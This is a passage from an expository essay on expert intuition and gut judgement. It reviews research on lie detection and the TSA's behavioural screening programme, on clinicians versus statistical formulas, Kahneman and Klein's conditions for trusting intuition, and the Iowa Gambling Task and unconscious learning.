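Hartwig and Bond then took the 57 cues for which they had correlations with both lying and being judged a liar. The more closely a cue went with lying, the more closely it tended to go with being judged a liar (a correlation of .59). In 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same speakers, the correlation averaged .72, though it ranged from −.68 to .97. Judges erred mainly by exaggerating how much the cues revealed, since the average cue had a strength of .25 as a predictor of verdicts and only .09 as a predictor of lies. Hartwig and Bond concluded that people mostly use the right cues without knowing it, and that their intuitions about lying are better than their explicit beliefs about how to detect it.

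The table gives some reason to qualify that. Competence, the cue that influenced judges most, was unrelated to lying in the three studies that measured it, though these covered only 90 speakers. People also trusted speakers with pleasant faces, who were about as likely to lie as anyone else, and speakers with baby faces. This fits the appetite view better than the hidden-reasoning view. The lens model can't decide between the two, because someone who infers honesty from a pleasant face and someone who just warms to it will give the same verdict.

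### Why they fail anyway

With Hartwig and Bond's estimates, the equation reads:

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The smallest number on the right is the predictability of the truth. If judges weighted the cues perfectly, raising the match to 1, their accuracy would rise only from .21 to .23. In 249 lens-model studies of other kinds of judgement, cues predicted the truth with an average correlation of .80. If cues predicted lying that well, the same judges, using cues as they do now, would reach an accuracy of .47. These figures suggest that people fail to catch liars because liars behave much like people who are telling the truth.

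This would explain why training improves lie detection so little. In one experiment that Hartwig and Bond describe, people got slightly better at spotting lies whether they had learned genuine cues or bogus ones.

But Hartwig and Bond calculated the .93 rather than measuring it. They divided .21, a figure from Bond and DePaulo, by the product of .36 and .63, which they had estimated from 59 and 30 samples of speakers respectively. One sentence of their paper gives .34 and .61 instead, and those figures would put the match just above 1, which is impossible for a correlation. The .63 also mostly describes the pooled verdicts of a group. The median study had 88 people judging 16 speakers, and a single person's verdicts would be harder to predict.

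The short equation also assumes that whatever the cues fail to explain about the truth is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain about the verdicts. That would be false if judges picked up a real sign that nobody had thought to measure, as the neonatal nurses may have done. The full equation adds a term for this. Write *T* for the predictability of the truth, *J* for the predictability of the judgement, *G* for the match and *C* for the correlation between the two unexplained parts:

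accuracy = *T* × *J* × *G* + *C* × √(1 − *T*²) × √(1 − *J*²)

In studies of other judgements, *C* is typically between .02 and .06. Hartwig and Bond put these values into the equation and got a match of .73 to .86. The average match in other fields is .80, so people who judge lies may use cues about as well as people who judge other things.

The cues may also be weaker than published studies suggest. Brennen and Magnussen (2022), in *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, endorse the psychologist Timothy Luke's argument that small studies are more likely to be published if they happen to find a large difference between liars and truth-tellers, because journals prefer positive results. Luke simulated this and found that even a slight bias could produce the existing literature if there were no usable cues. He also found that the more often researchers had studied a cue, the less evidence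 there was that it worked.

If Luke is right, .36 is too high. Under the short equation, even with a perfect match, judges whose verdicts are predictable at .63 can reach an accuracy of .21 only if the truth is predictable at .33 or more. If the true figure is lower than .33, either judges pick up something that researchers haven't measured or the .21 is also too high.

### Does it help to know the cues?

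In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people about 17 features of what speakers say, such as contradictions and unusual details. For each one, they said whether liars use it more than truth-tellers, less, or about the same. On average they got 5.5 of the 17 right. Earlier research had linked ten of the features to truth or lying, and the group as a whole recognised only two of them. They thought, for example, that liars correct themselves more often, when truth-tellers do.

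Each participant then judged eight accounts of bad experiences, such as an accident or a crime, half of them invented. They recognised 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the false ones, which is no better than guessing. Those with more correct beliefs found the true accounts slightly more credible (a correlation of .14), but their beliefs made no difference to how credible they found the false ones. Correct beliefs also had no statistically significant connection with how accurately participants classified either kind of account as "truthful" or "deceptive".

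This fits Hartwig and Bond's view that stated beliefs have little to do with how people judge. But most participants knew very little about the cues, so the study is weaker evidence of what real expertise in them might do.

A third of the participants watched the speakers on video, a third only heard them and a third read transcripts. The three groups did equally well, so seeing a speaker's face and hands didn't help, at least for these short accounts. Bond and DePaulo had also found evidence against relying on body language, since people judged lies more accurately when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them.

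### Does the unconscious know better?

Some psychologists think people detect lies well but don't know it. Leanne ten Brinke and two colleagues made this claim in *Some Evidence for Unconscious Lie Detection* (2014). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Response Times Do Not Imply Accurate Unconscious Lie Detection*, participants in their study watched interviews with people suspected of taking $100 from a bookshelf. All the suspects denied it, but half had done it. When participants said outright who was lying, they did no better than chance.

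Participants then sorted words such as "deceitful" and "honest" into the categories of lie and truth. Before each word, a suspect's photograph flashed up too briefly for them to notice. They were quicker to sort words like "deceitful" after a thief's face, and words like "honest" after an innocent person's. The researchers concluded that participants had unconsciously recognised the liars.

Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg re-analysed the data to test how well the reaction times identified a particular suspect as guilty or innocent. Accuracy was close to chance whatever cut-off they tried. They compared this to guessing people's sex from their weight. Men are heavier on average, but the two groups overlap so much that such guesses would often be wrong. Likewise, reaction times can differ on average and still be almost useless for judging any one suspect.

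Levine (2019), in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical*, argued that the unconscious measure outperformed spoken verdicts only because the spoken verdicts in these two experiments were unusually inaccurate. He measured accuracy in standard deviations above chance. The unconscious measure scored 0.32 in the first experiment and 0.27 in the second, while the spoken verdicts scored −0.23 and −0.01. Ordinary spoken verdicts average about 0.40 across the literature.

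In a later defence, *Can Ordinary People Detect Deception After All?*, ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) agreed that the effect was modest but suggested why people might hide such knowledge from themselves. Someone can lose a friend or a reputation over a false accusation. They proposed that people unconsciously register lies as threats, and become aware of them only when being fooled would do more harm than making the accusation. They cited experiments in which people judged better from 15 seconds of video than from three minutes, or when a second task kept their minds busy. In another, people did better if a distraction had stopped them from deliberating. Levine notes that other researchers repeated that last experiment and did not find the benefit.

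In *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, Stel, Schwarz and colleagues (2020) tried to show that deliberate thought makes people worse at detecting lies. They reasoned that distrust makes people think harder, and so rely on their false theories about liars. To create distrust without mentioning it, they had some of their 93 students squint while watching the videos of the $100 theft. The rest opened their eyes wide, which was meant to create trust. The wide-eyed students rated the liars as more deceptive than the truth-tellers, by 4.22 to 3.27 on a seven-point scale. Those who squinted rated the truth-tellers as more deceptive, by 4.15 to 3.27.

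In a second study, 54 students watched silent clips. Those who squinted were again more likely to judge honest speakers as dishonest, and they named more false cues when explaining their verdicts about honest speakers. But opening the eyes wide no longer helped students spot liars.

Levine replied that false cues can't explain such results. Averted eyes are useless as evidence, so a judge who relies on them should do no better or worse than chance. Judges would be wrong this consistently only if their cues pointed the wrong way or the speakers were unusual, and Levine thinks the speakers were unusual. Some liars are smooth and some honest people are awkward, and nearly everyone misjudges both. Each student in the second study saw only one of four clips, so a single awkward truth-teller could have produced much of the effect. The same explanation covers experiments in which intuition does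 better, because intuition should do well whenever the few speakers in a study happen to look as honest as they are.

Levine also doubts that people are unconsciously suspicious. Psychologists often have an assistant pose as another participant in an experiment, and the real participants almost never suspect the deception. Nobody has asked them to look for a lie, so they believe what they hear.

### Turning the feeling into a checklist

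If people respond to cues they can't name, a written list of cues might at least make them consistent. But by the lens equation, even someone who weighted the cues optimally and with perfect consistency would reach a correlation of only .36 with the truth, because the cues predict the truth no better than that. The limit is lower if Luke is right.

Checklists for what people say run into this limit. In the most widely used one, Criterion-Based Content Analysis, an assessor looks for signs of a real memory, such as unexpected complications or an admission of having forgotten something. Brennen and Magnussen report that, even on a generous estimate of how well the method works, a pass mark set to catch 95% of lies also labels 75% of true statements as lies. If the pass mark is set to mislabel only 1% of true statements, the method catches fewer than 9% of lies.

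Lists of signs can also fail on new cases. Ten Brinke had earlier studied people who made public appeals for missing relatives, including some who had killed the relative themselves. A raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more hedges such as "maybe" together distinguished honest from dishonest appeals with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* (2025) reports that these signs failed when she tested them on new cases.

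The largest attempt to turn body language into a rule was Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques, a programme the Transportation Security Administration developed for American airports after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Officers watched travellers for more than ninety signs of stress, fear and deception. Each sign scored points, and travellers whose total passed a threshold had to undergo extra screening. The programme followed the same four steps as the manager, but made them explicit and wrote down the weights.

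In November 2013 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported that the Transportation Security Administration had spent about $900 million since 2007 on a programme to identify suspicious travellers by their behaviour, and could not show that it worked. The auditors reviewed research on lie detection and found that people who judge by behaviour detect lies about as well as chance, or slightly better. They also found that some officers picked out travellers far more often than others, so the agency's list of suspicious signs had not made their judgements consistent. They recommended that Congress and the agency limit further funding. The agency later cut the list to 36 signs. In 2017 the auditors checked the 178 sources the agency cited to support the new list, many of which were news articles or opinion pieces, and found valid evidence for only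 eight of the signs.

The agency had copies of the papers by Bond and DePaulo and by Hartwig and Bond. Both are among the agency's documents that the American Civil Liberties Union has published.

Better officers could not have made the programme work, because attackers are so rare. Ordinary people judge 47% of liars and 39% of truth-tellers to be lying. If officers picked out attackers and other travellers at those rates, and one traveller in a million was planning an attack, being picked out would raise the chance that a traveller was an attacker to 1.2 in a million. Biederman and Shiffrar's instruction sheet worked because it described something that chick sexers demonstrably did well, whereas nobody had shown that the skill the airport list was supposed to pass on existed.

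Hartwig and Bond recommend making liars easier to distinguish from truth-tellers rather than trying to improve the people judging them. In an experiment they describe, liars and truth-tellers had all touched a briefcase, and the liars had also stolen a wallet from it. When the interviewer began by mentioning the fingerprints on the briefcase, everyone had an innocent explanation, and observers could not tell who was lying. When the interviewer instead withheld the fingerprint evidence and asked whether the person had seen or touched a briefcase, many liars said they had never been near it. Observers could then use the contradiction between the denials and the fingerprints instead of reading faces. Brennen and Magnussen also advise police to let people talk freely and present the evidence late.

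### Half a minute of a teacher

People do much better at some judgements from body language. In the best-known example, *Half a Minute* (1993), the psychologists Nalini Ambady and Robert Rosenthal showed three silent ten-second clips of each of 13 university teachers to nine students who had never met them. The students rated the teachers on qualities such as warmth and confidence, and their combined ratings correlated at .76 with the end-of-term evaluations by the teachers' own students. Ratings based on clips of a few seconds were nearly as accurate. Overall impressions predicted the evaluations better than counts of particular movements did, much as general impressions like ambivalence influence verdicts about lying more than most single gestures do.

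With only 13 teachers, the true correlation could plausibly be from about .36 to .92. Even the lower figure would be higher than the .21 for lies. One likely reason for the difference is that teachers do not try to hide their manner, while liars try hard to look honest.

Another reason is that the raters were predicting end-of-term evaluations, which are themselves impressions of the teacher. Strangers and students may both have been responding to the same smile and easy posture. In lens model terms, the teacher's visible manner predicts the strangers' verdict well, but it also partly makes up the students' evaluations, the "truth" that the verdict is supposed to match.

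Later research suggests that neither group was judging how much a teacher teaches. In 2017, Bob Uttl and colleagues combined studies in which many groups of students took the same course with different teachers and sat the same exam. Students whose teachers had higher evaluations did not learn more. Shana Carpenter and colleagues tested the effect of manner directly in 2013, using two videos of one lecturer giving the same short explanation. In one she stood upright, made eye contact and spoke fluently, and in the other she hunched over her notes and stumbled. Students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more of it, but when tested they remembered about as much as the others.

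## Clinicians' diagnoses: when a formula copies the judge

Clinical psychologists often have to diagnose patients or predict their behaviour from interviews and test scores. In the 1940s many of them thought this took a trained feeling for the individual case that no statistic could replace. The American psychologist Paul Meehl tested that belief in his book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He collected about 20 studies that compared how well experts, mostly clinical psychologists, and simple statistical rules predicted outcomes ranging from success at college to violence. According to Kahneman and Klein, the rules were more accurate in almost every study, though they used only part of the information the experts had.

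In *Why I Do Not Attend Case Conferences*, Meehl (1973) says his views puzzled graduate students because he had himself been treating patients for almost thirty years. He stayed away from the conferences because his colleagues trusted their intuitions uncritically and ignored elementary statistics, such as how common an outcome is to begin with.

In 2000 William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 such comparisons, most of them in medicine and clinical psychology. Kahneman and Klein report that the rules did better in 63, the clinicians in eight, and the other 65 showed no difference. When the two do equally well, the rule is still preferable because it costs less than a clinician's time. The philosophers Bishop and Trout conclude that experts should sometimes replace their own judgement with a formula that "a smart 8-year-old could solve".

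### Twenty-nine clinicians and their copies

Building a rule of this kind requires records of how earlier cases turned out, and often there are none. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who judges from a telephone call how likely the caller is to attempt suicide, and only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg asked whether a formula could improve on such judgements without any information about outcomes. His method, judgemental bootstrapping, replaces a judge with a formula fitted to that judge's past judgements.

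Goldberg tried it on data that Meehl had collected from seven hospitals and clinics. The 861 patients had all taken the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that gives a profile of scores, and Goldberg used 11 of its scales. Each patient had a clear diagnosis of either psychosis, in which people lose touch with reality, or neurosis, an older term for milder conditions such as lasting anxiety. Meehl had picked this task because psychologists believed that the shape of the whole profile mattered. If they were right, a formula that just added up the scores should do badly.

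Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated each profile, without meeting the patient, on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg then used linear regression to find the 11 weights that best reproduced the ratings when he multiplied each score by its weight and added the results. He used the diagnoses only afterwards, to see whether the psychologist's ratings or the formula's matched them more closely.

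| Judge or formula | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Least accurate clinician | .14 |
| Typical clinician | .28 |
| Typical copy | .31 |
| Average of all 29 clinicians' ratings | .35 |
| Most accurate clinician | .39 |
| Most accurate copy | .43 |
| Five of the scales, weighted equally | .44 |
| Best possible weights for all 11 scales | .46 |

The copy was more accurate than its clinician in 25 of 29 cases, and no clinician beat the copy by more than .01. Goldberg also tested the copies on patients they had not been fitted to. Copies fitted to half the patients were more accurate than the clinicians in 86% of comparisons on the other half. Copies fitted to only 86 patients were more accurate in 72%.

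The typical gain was small, though, and at one site the typical clinician did better than the formula that copied them (.20 against .13). The study also measured accuracy against diagnoses that somebody had made. Goldberg marks only three of the seven groups of patients as uncontaminated. In the other four, whoever made the diagnosis may have seen the test results first. In the three uncontaminated groups, the typical clinician's accuracy was between .15 and .20.

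### Why a copy can do better than the original

Goldberg's explanation is that a clinician "has his days". Tiredness, boredom and distraction affect a clinician's ratings, so the same profile might get an 8 on Monday morning and a 6 on Friday afternoon. The formula would give it a 7 both times. It weights each scale as the clinician usually does and leaves out the variation, which has nothing to do with the patient and so can only reduce accuracy.

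A copy's verdicts are perfectly predictable from the cues, so in the short lens equation the predictability of the judgement becomes 1 and drops out:

accuracy of the copy = predictability of the truth × match

*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) combined half a century of lens-model studies. In the version published in 2008, people's judgements had an average accuracy of .56. The average predictability was .80 for the truth and .81 for the judgements, and the average match was .80. A perfectly consistent copy of the average judge would therefore have an accuracy of about .80 × .80 = .64.

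This is only approximate, because the product of several averages is not the average of the products. The three averages multiply to .52, but people actually scored .56. In their 2007 version, however, Karelaia and Hogarth also calculated the copy's accuracy separately for each task, and the average was again .64, against .55 for the judges.

For lie detection, the same calculation gives .36 × .93, or about .33, compared with the .21 that people achieve. With Hartwig and Bond's lower estimates of the match, .73 to .86, the formula would reach between .26 and .31. That would be a real improvement, but the formula would still be poor at detecting lies. Using it would also require someone to watch each speaker and rate how ambivalent or nervous they seemed.

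"Consistency" is a slightly misleading name for the term that drops out. A judge who changes from day to day is hard to predict with a weighted sum, but so is a judge who always follows the same complicated rule. The copy loses the complicated rule along with the bad days. Goldberg's equation separates the two effects. It uses the letters of the full lens equation (*T* and *J* for the predictability of truth and judgement, *G* for the match, *C* for the link between the unexplained parts):

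gain from copying = *T* × *G* × (1 − *J*) − *C* × √(1 − *T*²) × √(1 − *J*²)

For the typical clinician, *T* was .46, *G* was .68, *J* was .77 and *C* was .08. The first part is about .07 and the second about .05, which leaves a gain of between .02 and .03. So the clinicians knew something about these profiles that a weighted sum missed. Losing that knowledge cancelled more than half of what the copies gained by being consistent.

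The averaged ratings support this. When Goldberg averaged all 29 ratings of each patient, the clinicians' random errors mostly cancelled out, and accuracy rose to .35. A formula that copied this average scored .33. There was little random error left to remove, so copying mainly lost knowledge that the clinicians shared. Goldberg thought that pooling judges might generally work better than copying one, but pooling requires every clinician to look at every case.

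### What the formula makes explicit

Goldberg's formulas do well on two of the three tests of explicitness. They predicted the typical clinician's ratings with a correlation of .77, and a novice could apply them by hand and do slightly better than the expert. A novice using the chick sexers' instruction sheet could not be sure of doing that in a hatchery. The formulas have this advantage partly because the questionnaire had already turned the patient into 11 numbers. They don't show whether judges can state their own grounds, which is the remaining test.

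A formula may give the same diagnoses as a clinician but work in a different way, so the match doesn't show that the clinician was unknowingly using the formula. The psychologist Paul Hoffman made this point in 1960, when he called such formulas "paramorphic" representations of judgement. He took the word from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different internal structures.

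Suppose a clinician scores two symptoms from 1 to 3 and multiplies the scores, because she thinks each symptom makes the other more serious. Across the nine possible pairs of scores, a formula that adds them will correlate with her verdicts at .96, though she never adds anything. Goldberg describes an experiment by Yntema and Torgerson in which people learned to judge objects by size, shape and colour. The experimenters made the correct answer depend on how the three features combined, so that adding was the wrong rule. One person reached an accuracy of .84, but a formula that added up that person's weights for the three features reached .89.

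Robyn Dawes, who worked with Goldberg in Oregon, found a stronger reason for doubt. He called weighted sums "improper linear models" if their weights had not been chosen to predict the outcome as well as possible. A copy of a judge is one kind. In 1974 he and Bernard Corrigan tried another, with weights picked at random except that each cue had to count in the right direction. For Goldberg's patients, these random formulas had an average accuracy of .30, compared with .31 for the copies and .28 for the clinicians. When students at Illinois predicted other students' grades, their predictions scored .33, their copies .50 and the random formulas .51.

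Exact weights matter less than one would expect. If two cues are unrelated and vary equally, a formula that counts them equally will correlate at .95 with one that counts the second double. The success of the copies is therefore poor evidence that Goldberg had uncovered the weights each clinician used. Any formula that consistently added up sensible cues in the right direction would have done about as well. Such a formula draws mainly on the experts' knowledge of which cues to look at and which way each one points, and they could probably have stated much of that if asked.

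### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the best-known argument for letting a clinician overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the clinician knows he has just broken his leg. The clinician should ignore the formula, which leaves out broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the records.

The encyclopedia entry *Paul Meehl* also gives his reply. A broken leg is a fact that anyone can check, and it almost guarantees that the man will stay at home. Mental health workers hardly ever have a fact like that. Instead, they have an impression that this patient is different. In the studies Meehl collected, clinicians had more information than the rules used but were still less accurate, which suggests that such impressions do not help on the whole.

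When a formula gives yes-or-no answers, a clinician who overrules it improves the results only if more than half of the answers he reverses were wrong. Suppose the formula is right for 70 patients out of 100, and he reverses 20 of its answers. If his choices are no better than random, he will correct about six mistakes and create about 14, and the number of right answers will fall to about 62. To improve the results, he has to be good at spotting the formula's errors, which is a different skill from diagnosis. A clinic could find out whether its staff have this skill by recording every reversal and counting how many were correct.

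Goldberg's clinicians saw only the scores that went into the formula, so they had no chance to notice a broken leg. Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that when judges can look for themselves, they use information the researchers left out. *C* averaged only .03 in tasks where the researchers gave people the cues as numbers, but .13 where people had to find or assess the cues themselves. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a related experiment in which doctors diagnosed skin diseases from photographs. Reading a list of all the visible signs before seeing the photograph helped trainees, but family doctors and dermatologists did better when they looked at the photograph in their usual way.

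Replacing judges with formulas that copy them also seems to help less when the judges are experts. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) compared judges with their copies on 52 tasks, most of them close to real work, and the copies did better on 42. Their average lead was .12 over novices but only .03 over experts.

So these formulas miss some knowledge, and a clinician who can say "he has broken his leg" has a good reason to overrule one. Once the clinician has said it, somebody can add an exception for broken legs. But nobody can list beforehand every fact that might turn out to matter, which is the same difficulty Harry Collins found with laser papers.

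### Two conditions for trusting an intuition

Daniel Kahneman read Meehl's book in 1955, when he was a young psychologist in the Israel Defense Forces. One of his duties was to assess candidates for officer training, using field tests, other observations and an interview. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and was convinced he could tell how the man would do in training and later in combat. Statistics from the officer school then showed that the assessments had almost no value. He was struck that he still felt just as sure about the next candidate, and he named this feeling the illusion of validity.

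Gary Klein had spent his career with fire commanders whose intuitions saved lives. When the two men wrote their joint paper, they expected to disagree, and found that they had been studying different kinds of work. They concluded that an intuition deserves trust when it meets two conditions:

1. The environment contains valid cues, so that things a person could observe are reliably connected with what happens next.
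2. The person has had a good chance to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

The first condition does not require certainty. Poker meets it, because a skilled player can recognise a good bet and still lose the hand.

Forecasting tomorrow's temperature meets both conditions. Today's weather is closely connected with tomorrow's, and the forecaster finds out within a day whether she was right, hundreds of times a year. Kaufmann and Wittmann include a study of four forecasters in which formulas that copied their temperature and rainfall forecasts were no more accurate than the forecasters, as we would expect if they already used their cues well and consistently. Forecasters do less well with hail, according to Kahneman and Klein.

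Picking stocks fails the first condition. If public information could show that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price, so a trader may have little to learn even from thirty years of practice. Choosing officers or employees is hard partly because the selector never sees how the people he rejected would have done.

In many jobs, people are expert at some tasks but not others, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". They cite a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who listed occupations in which studies had found expertise, such as livestock judging, and those in which experienced people did badly, such as clinical psychology. Nurses, doctors and auditors were on both lists. An auditor may be expert at checking what customers owe a company but much worse at sensing fraud. Psychotherapists see at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but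 may never learn how the patient is doing five years later. They can become good at judging immediate reactions and carry that confidence over to predicting long-term outcomes.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to tell which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, and did not wash his hands in between. He was infecting the patients he picked, so their illness appeared to confirm his judgement.

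Larrick and Feiler report that people who are 90% confident of a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Kahneman and Klein think this is because people's confidence depends on how consistent their information is, even when it is poor. Weak signs that share one cause, like the shy employee's, can therefore feel convincing. People cannot tell from how an intuition feels whether it is based on skill, so Kahneman and Klein advise those deciding whether to trust an expert to ignore how certain the expert sounds and ask about the environment and the expert's history in it.

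They recommend a formula where cues exist but are weak. Their example is approving personal loans, where few borrowers default and the warning signs are faint. A formula can detect faint signs and apply them consistently. But somebody has to keep checking it, because conditions change and people overseeing an automatic system tend to stop paying attention.

### How well the conditions hold up

The conditions are sensible but loose. Kahneman and Klein do not say how regular an environment has to be, and they sometimes judge its regularity by how well experts perform in it. Philip Tetlock had found that political experts were no better at long-term forecasts than ordinary newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein took this as a sign that the events were unpredictable. If so, the unpredictability cannot also be independent evidence that the experts lacked skill. The lens model avoids this circularity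 because it measures how well the cues predict the truth, regardless of how well anyone judges. In Goldberg's study that figure was .46, so even perfect use of the scores would have left most of the differences between patients unexplained. But this measure will be too low wherever experts have noticed a cue that researchers haven't.

Some evidence goes against the condition about feedback. In the learning experiments that Karelaia and Hogarth reviewed, people's accuracy rose by .18 on average with practice, and telling them the right answer after each judgement did not detectably add to this. Telling them how each cue was related to the truth did help. For a clinician, the first kind of information would be "this patient turned out to be psychotic", and the second would be "high scores on this scale go with psychosis". The chick sexers' instruction sheet gave the second kind, and it worked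 in a minute. But most of these experiments were laboratory tasks of about a hundred trials. A nurse or forecaster has years, and may learn the same things from outcomes, though more slowly than from an explanation.

If practice gives people valid intuitions, experts should also be more accurate than novices. Karelaia and Hogarth found no difference in accuracy after allowing for how predictable the tasks were, though experts were more consistent. Kaufmann and Wittmann's figures look more favourable to experts, but the margins of error overlap, and they did not think they had clear evidence that expertise mattered. Both reviews mostly compare experts at one task with novices at another. Only one of Kaufmann and Wittmann's 35 studies, on weather forecasting, directly compared experts and novices on the same tasks, and it had two experts and two students.

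## Card gambling and moral disgust: gut judgement as feeling

Kahneman's illusion of validity was a feeling of certainty that persisted regardless of the statistics. Perhaps every gut judgement is only a feeling, and people like or dislike an option as they do a food, then find the reasons afterwards. Plato used this appetite view against the cook. Since the 1990s psychologists have given it much better support than he did, and some have come close to treating it as a point in the appetites' favour.

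At its strongest, the view rests on three claims about the evidence: feelings steer people towards good choices before they have any reasons, people who have lost those feelings choose badly even when they know the reasons, and people keep a moral verdict even after an interviewer has refuted every reason they give for it. If all three are right, reasoning, whether conscious or hidden, contributes little to a gut judgement.

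### Four decks of cards

The first two claims come from a card game that Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues developed at the University of Iowa to study patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a lower, central area at the front of the brain. These patients often did well on intelligence tests but had weakened emotional reactions and made poor decisions in their own lives.

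In the Iowa Gambling Task, a player gets $2,000 in play money and turns cards from four decks, one card at a time. Every card pays something, and some also carry a loss. Nobody tells the player which decks are good or that the game will end after 100 cards. The losses in the first ten cards of each deck, which *Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* sets out in order, look like this:

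| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, of $150 to $350 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One, of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, of $50 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One, of $250 | +$250 |

On average, a card from A or B costs the player $25 and a card from C or D earns $25. But A and B seem better at first, and deck B pays $100 card after card until the player draws the big loss.

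While people played, the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises when someone sweats very slightly. They also stopped the game after 20 cards, and every ten cards after that, to ask what the player knew and felt about the game. *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997) reported that healthy players began to choose well, and to sweat ahead of risky choices, before they could say which choices were risky. These players expressed a hunch at around card 50 on average, and by about card 80 most could explain which decks were bad and why. The patients never sweated in advance. Some of them worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

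Damasio explained this with the somatic marker hypothesis. After a few losses, the thought of a deck brings back an unpleasant bodily state, or the brain's imitation of one, and this "somatic marker" steers the player away from the deck. The player may notice it as a gut feeling or not notice it at all. The patients matter most to the appetite view because they seem to have known which decks were bad but lacked the marker, and their knowledge didn't improve their choices.

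### What the players could say

The claim that players chose well before they knew why depends on how thoroughly researchers questioned them. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, pointed out that players told "Tell me all you know about what is going on in this game" may leave out anything they are unsure of. They had 40 students play the game. Half heard the original questions, and the other half filled in a detailed questionnaire each time the game stopped.

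The questionnaire asked players to rate each deck and to name the one they would choose if they could use only one from then on. It also asked what they expected to gain or lose per card, how much the deck paid, how many cards in ten carried a loss, and how large the average loss was. From the last three answers Maia and McClelland worked out what the player ought to expect:

calculated net = win per card − (losses in ten cards ÷ 10) × average loss

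Suppose a player says that deck B pays $100 a card, with a loss of about $1,300 on one card in ten. By her figures, the loss averages $130 a card, so she would lose $30 a card overall. If she says that deck D pays $50 a card, with a loss of about $200 on one card in ten, she would gain $30 a card. She has a reason to prefer D, even if she has never done the sum.

The researchers credited a player with Level 1 knowledge for preferring one of the two best decks without giving figures to support the preference, and with Level 2 for also giving figures that supported a good deck. The researchers counted a choice as good if it matched the player's experience so far, because the $100 decks have paid best early in the game, so preferring them then is reasonable.

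Players asked the original questions gave much the same results as in 1997, choosing well while they could express only a hunch. Most players given the questionnaire showed knowledge of the best decks at the first stop, after 20 cards. At most stops, more of them could name a good deck than were choosing one. Nearly everyone who was choosing well also gave figures that justified the choice. Apart from one man who seemed to be playing at random, only one player chose well and preferred the right deck without support from her estimates or the calculation. Her comments on the decks gave a reason that was missing from the numbers.

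Maia and McClelland did not claim that this knowledge produced the choices. A player could have picked deck D on a feeling and worked out the figures from memory when asked. The ratings are also ambiguous, because "I'd give that deck a minus six" may itself report a gut feeling. *Learning to suppress a distractor may not be unconscious*, which concerns a visual search task, warns against relying too heavily on this possibility. If researchers take failure on a test of awareness as proof of unconscious learning, and then attribute success to an unconscious hunch, the test can't distinguish conscious from unconscious learning. The figures are harder to attribute to gut feeling than the ratings are, because a feeling about deck B would not include the size of its losses.

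### How to show that someone doesn't know

Shanks and St. John (1994), in *Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems*, set out two conditions that an experiment must meet before anyone concludes that people know something unconsciously. Under the Information Criterion, the experimenter must ask about the information people are actually using. Under the Sensitivity Criterion, the test of awareness must be sensitive enough to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge.

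They illustrated both with an experiment by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, in which people watched for a target that jumped between the four quarters of a screen. The combination of its positions on four of the first six trials determined where it would appear on the seventh. Over thousands of rounds people got faster at finding it there, yet none could state a rule. But the researchers gave credit only for a complete sequence. When the target appeared in one particular quarter on the sixth trial, two of the quarters became twice as likely as the others on the seventh. Anyone who had noticed this would have been faster but still counted as unaware. The researchers also questioned people without the screen and keys that might have jogged their memories, and people recognise many things they cannot recall.

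Arthur Reber's experiments on artificial grammars are the most famous evidence for unconscious knowledge, but the same two conditions raise doubts about them. Reber drew a small network of points joined by lettered arrows. Following the arrows from the start to an exit spells out a "grammatical" string. In 1967 he had people memorise some of these strings and then judge whether new ones fitted the rules. They judged 79% of 44 strings correctly, when guessing would give about half, but could not state the rules. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the grammar.

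Shanks and St. John thought that most participants in these experiments had never learned the grammar. MVT, VXM, MTTV, MTTTVT and VXVRXR all fit one such grammar. Someone who has seen these strings might remember that they begin with M or V and often contain VX and TT, and so suspect that a string such as XRMT doesn't belong. People can report fragments like these when asked. Computer models that store strings and fragments, but no grammar, also come close to human scores. If an experimenter asks for the rules, a person can truthfully say they don't know any, but that answer leaves out the fragments they do know.

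Newell and Shanks expanded the conditions to four in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). They added that a test of awareness should be free of outside pressures, such as a wish to please the experimenter, and should come during the task or straight after it. They praised Maia and McClelland's questionnaire as careful, and found little convincing evidence in the research they reviewed that unconscious influences affect decisions. Some commentators on the review thought this conclusion premature for the card game.

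Other recent work suggests that people are often aware of a feeling that guides their choices. Williams and Xue (2024), in *Learning without awareness revisited and reconsidered*, taught people a partly invented language in which the choice between words like "the" depended on whether the noun referred to a living thing. Those who neither reported nor recognised the rule still chose the right word more often than chance. Their ratings of their own answers, and the similarity of the test phrases to ones they had studied, fitted the idea that they relied on a conscious sense of familiarity. Turnbull, Bowman and colleagues (2014), in *Emotion-based learning*, reviewed research on the gambling task and likewise concluded that players readily become aware of which decks are good, though in a fairly unfocused way.

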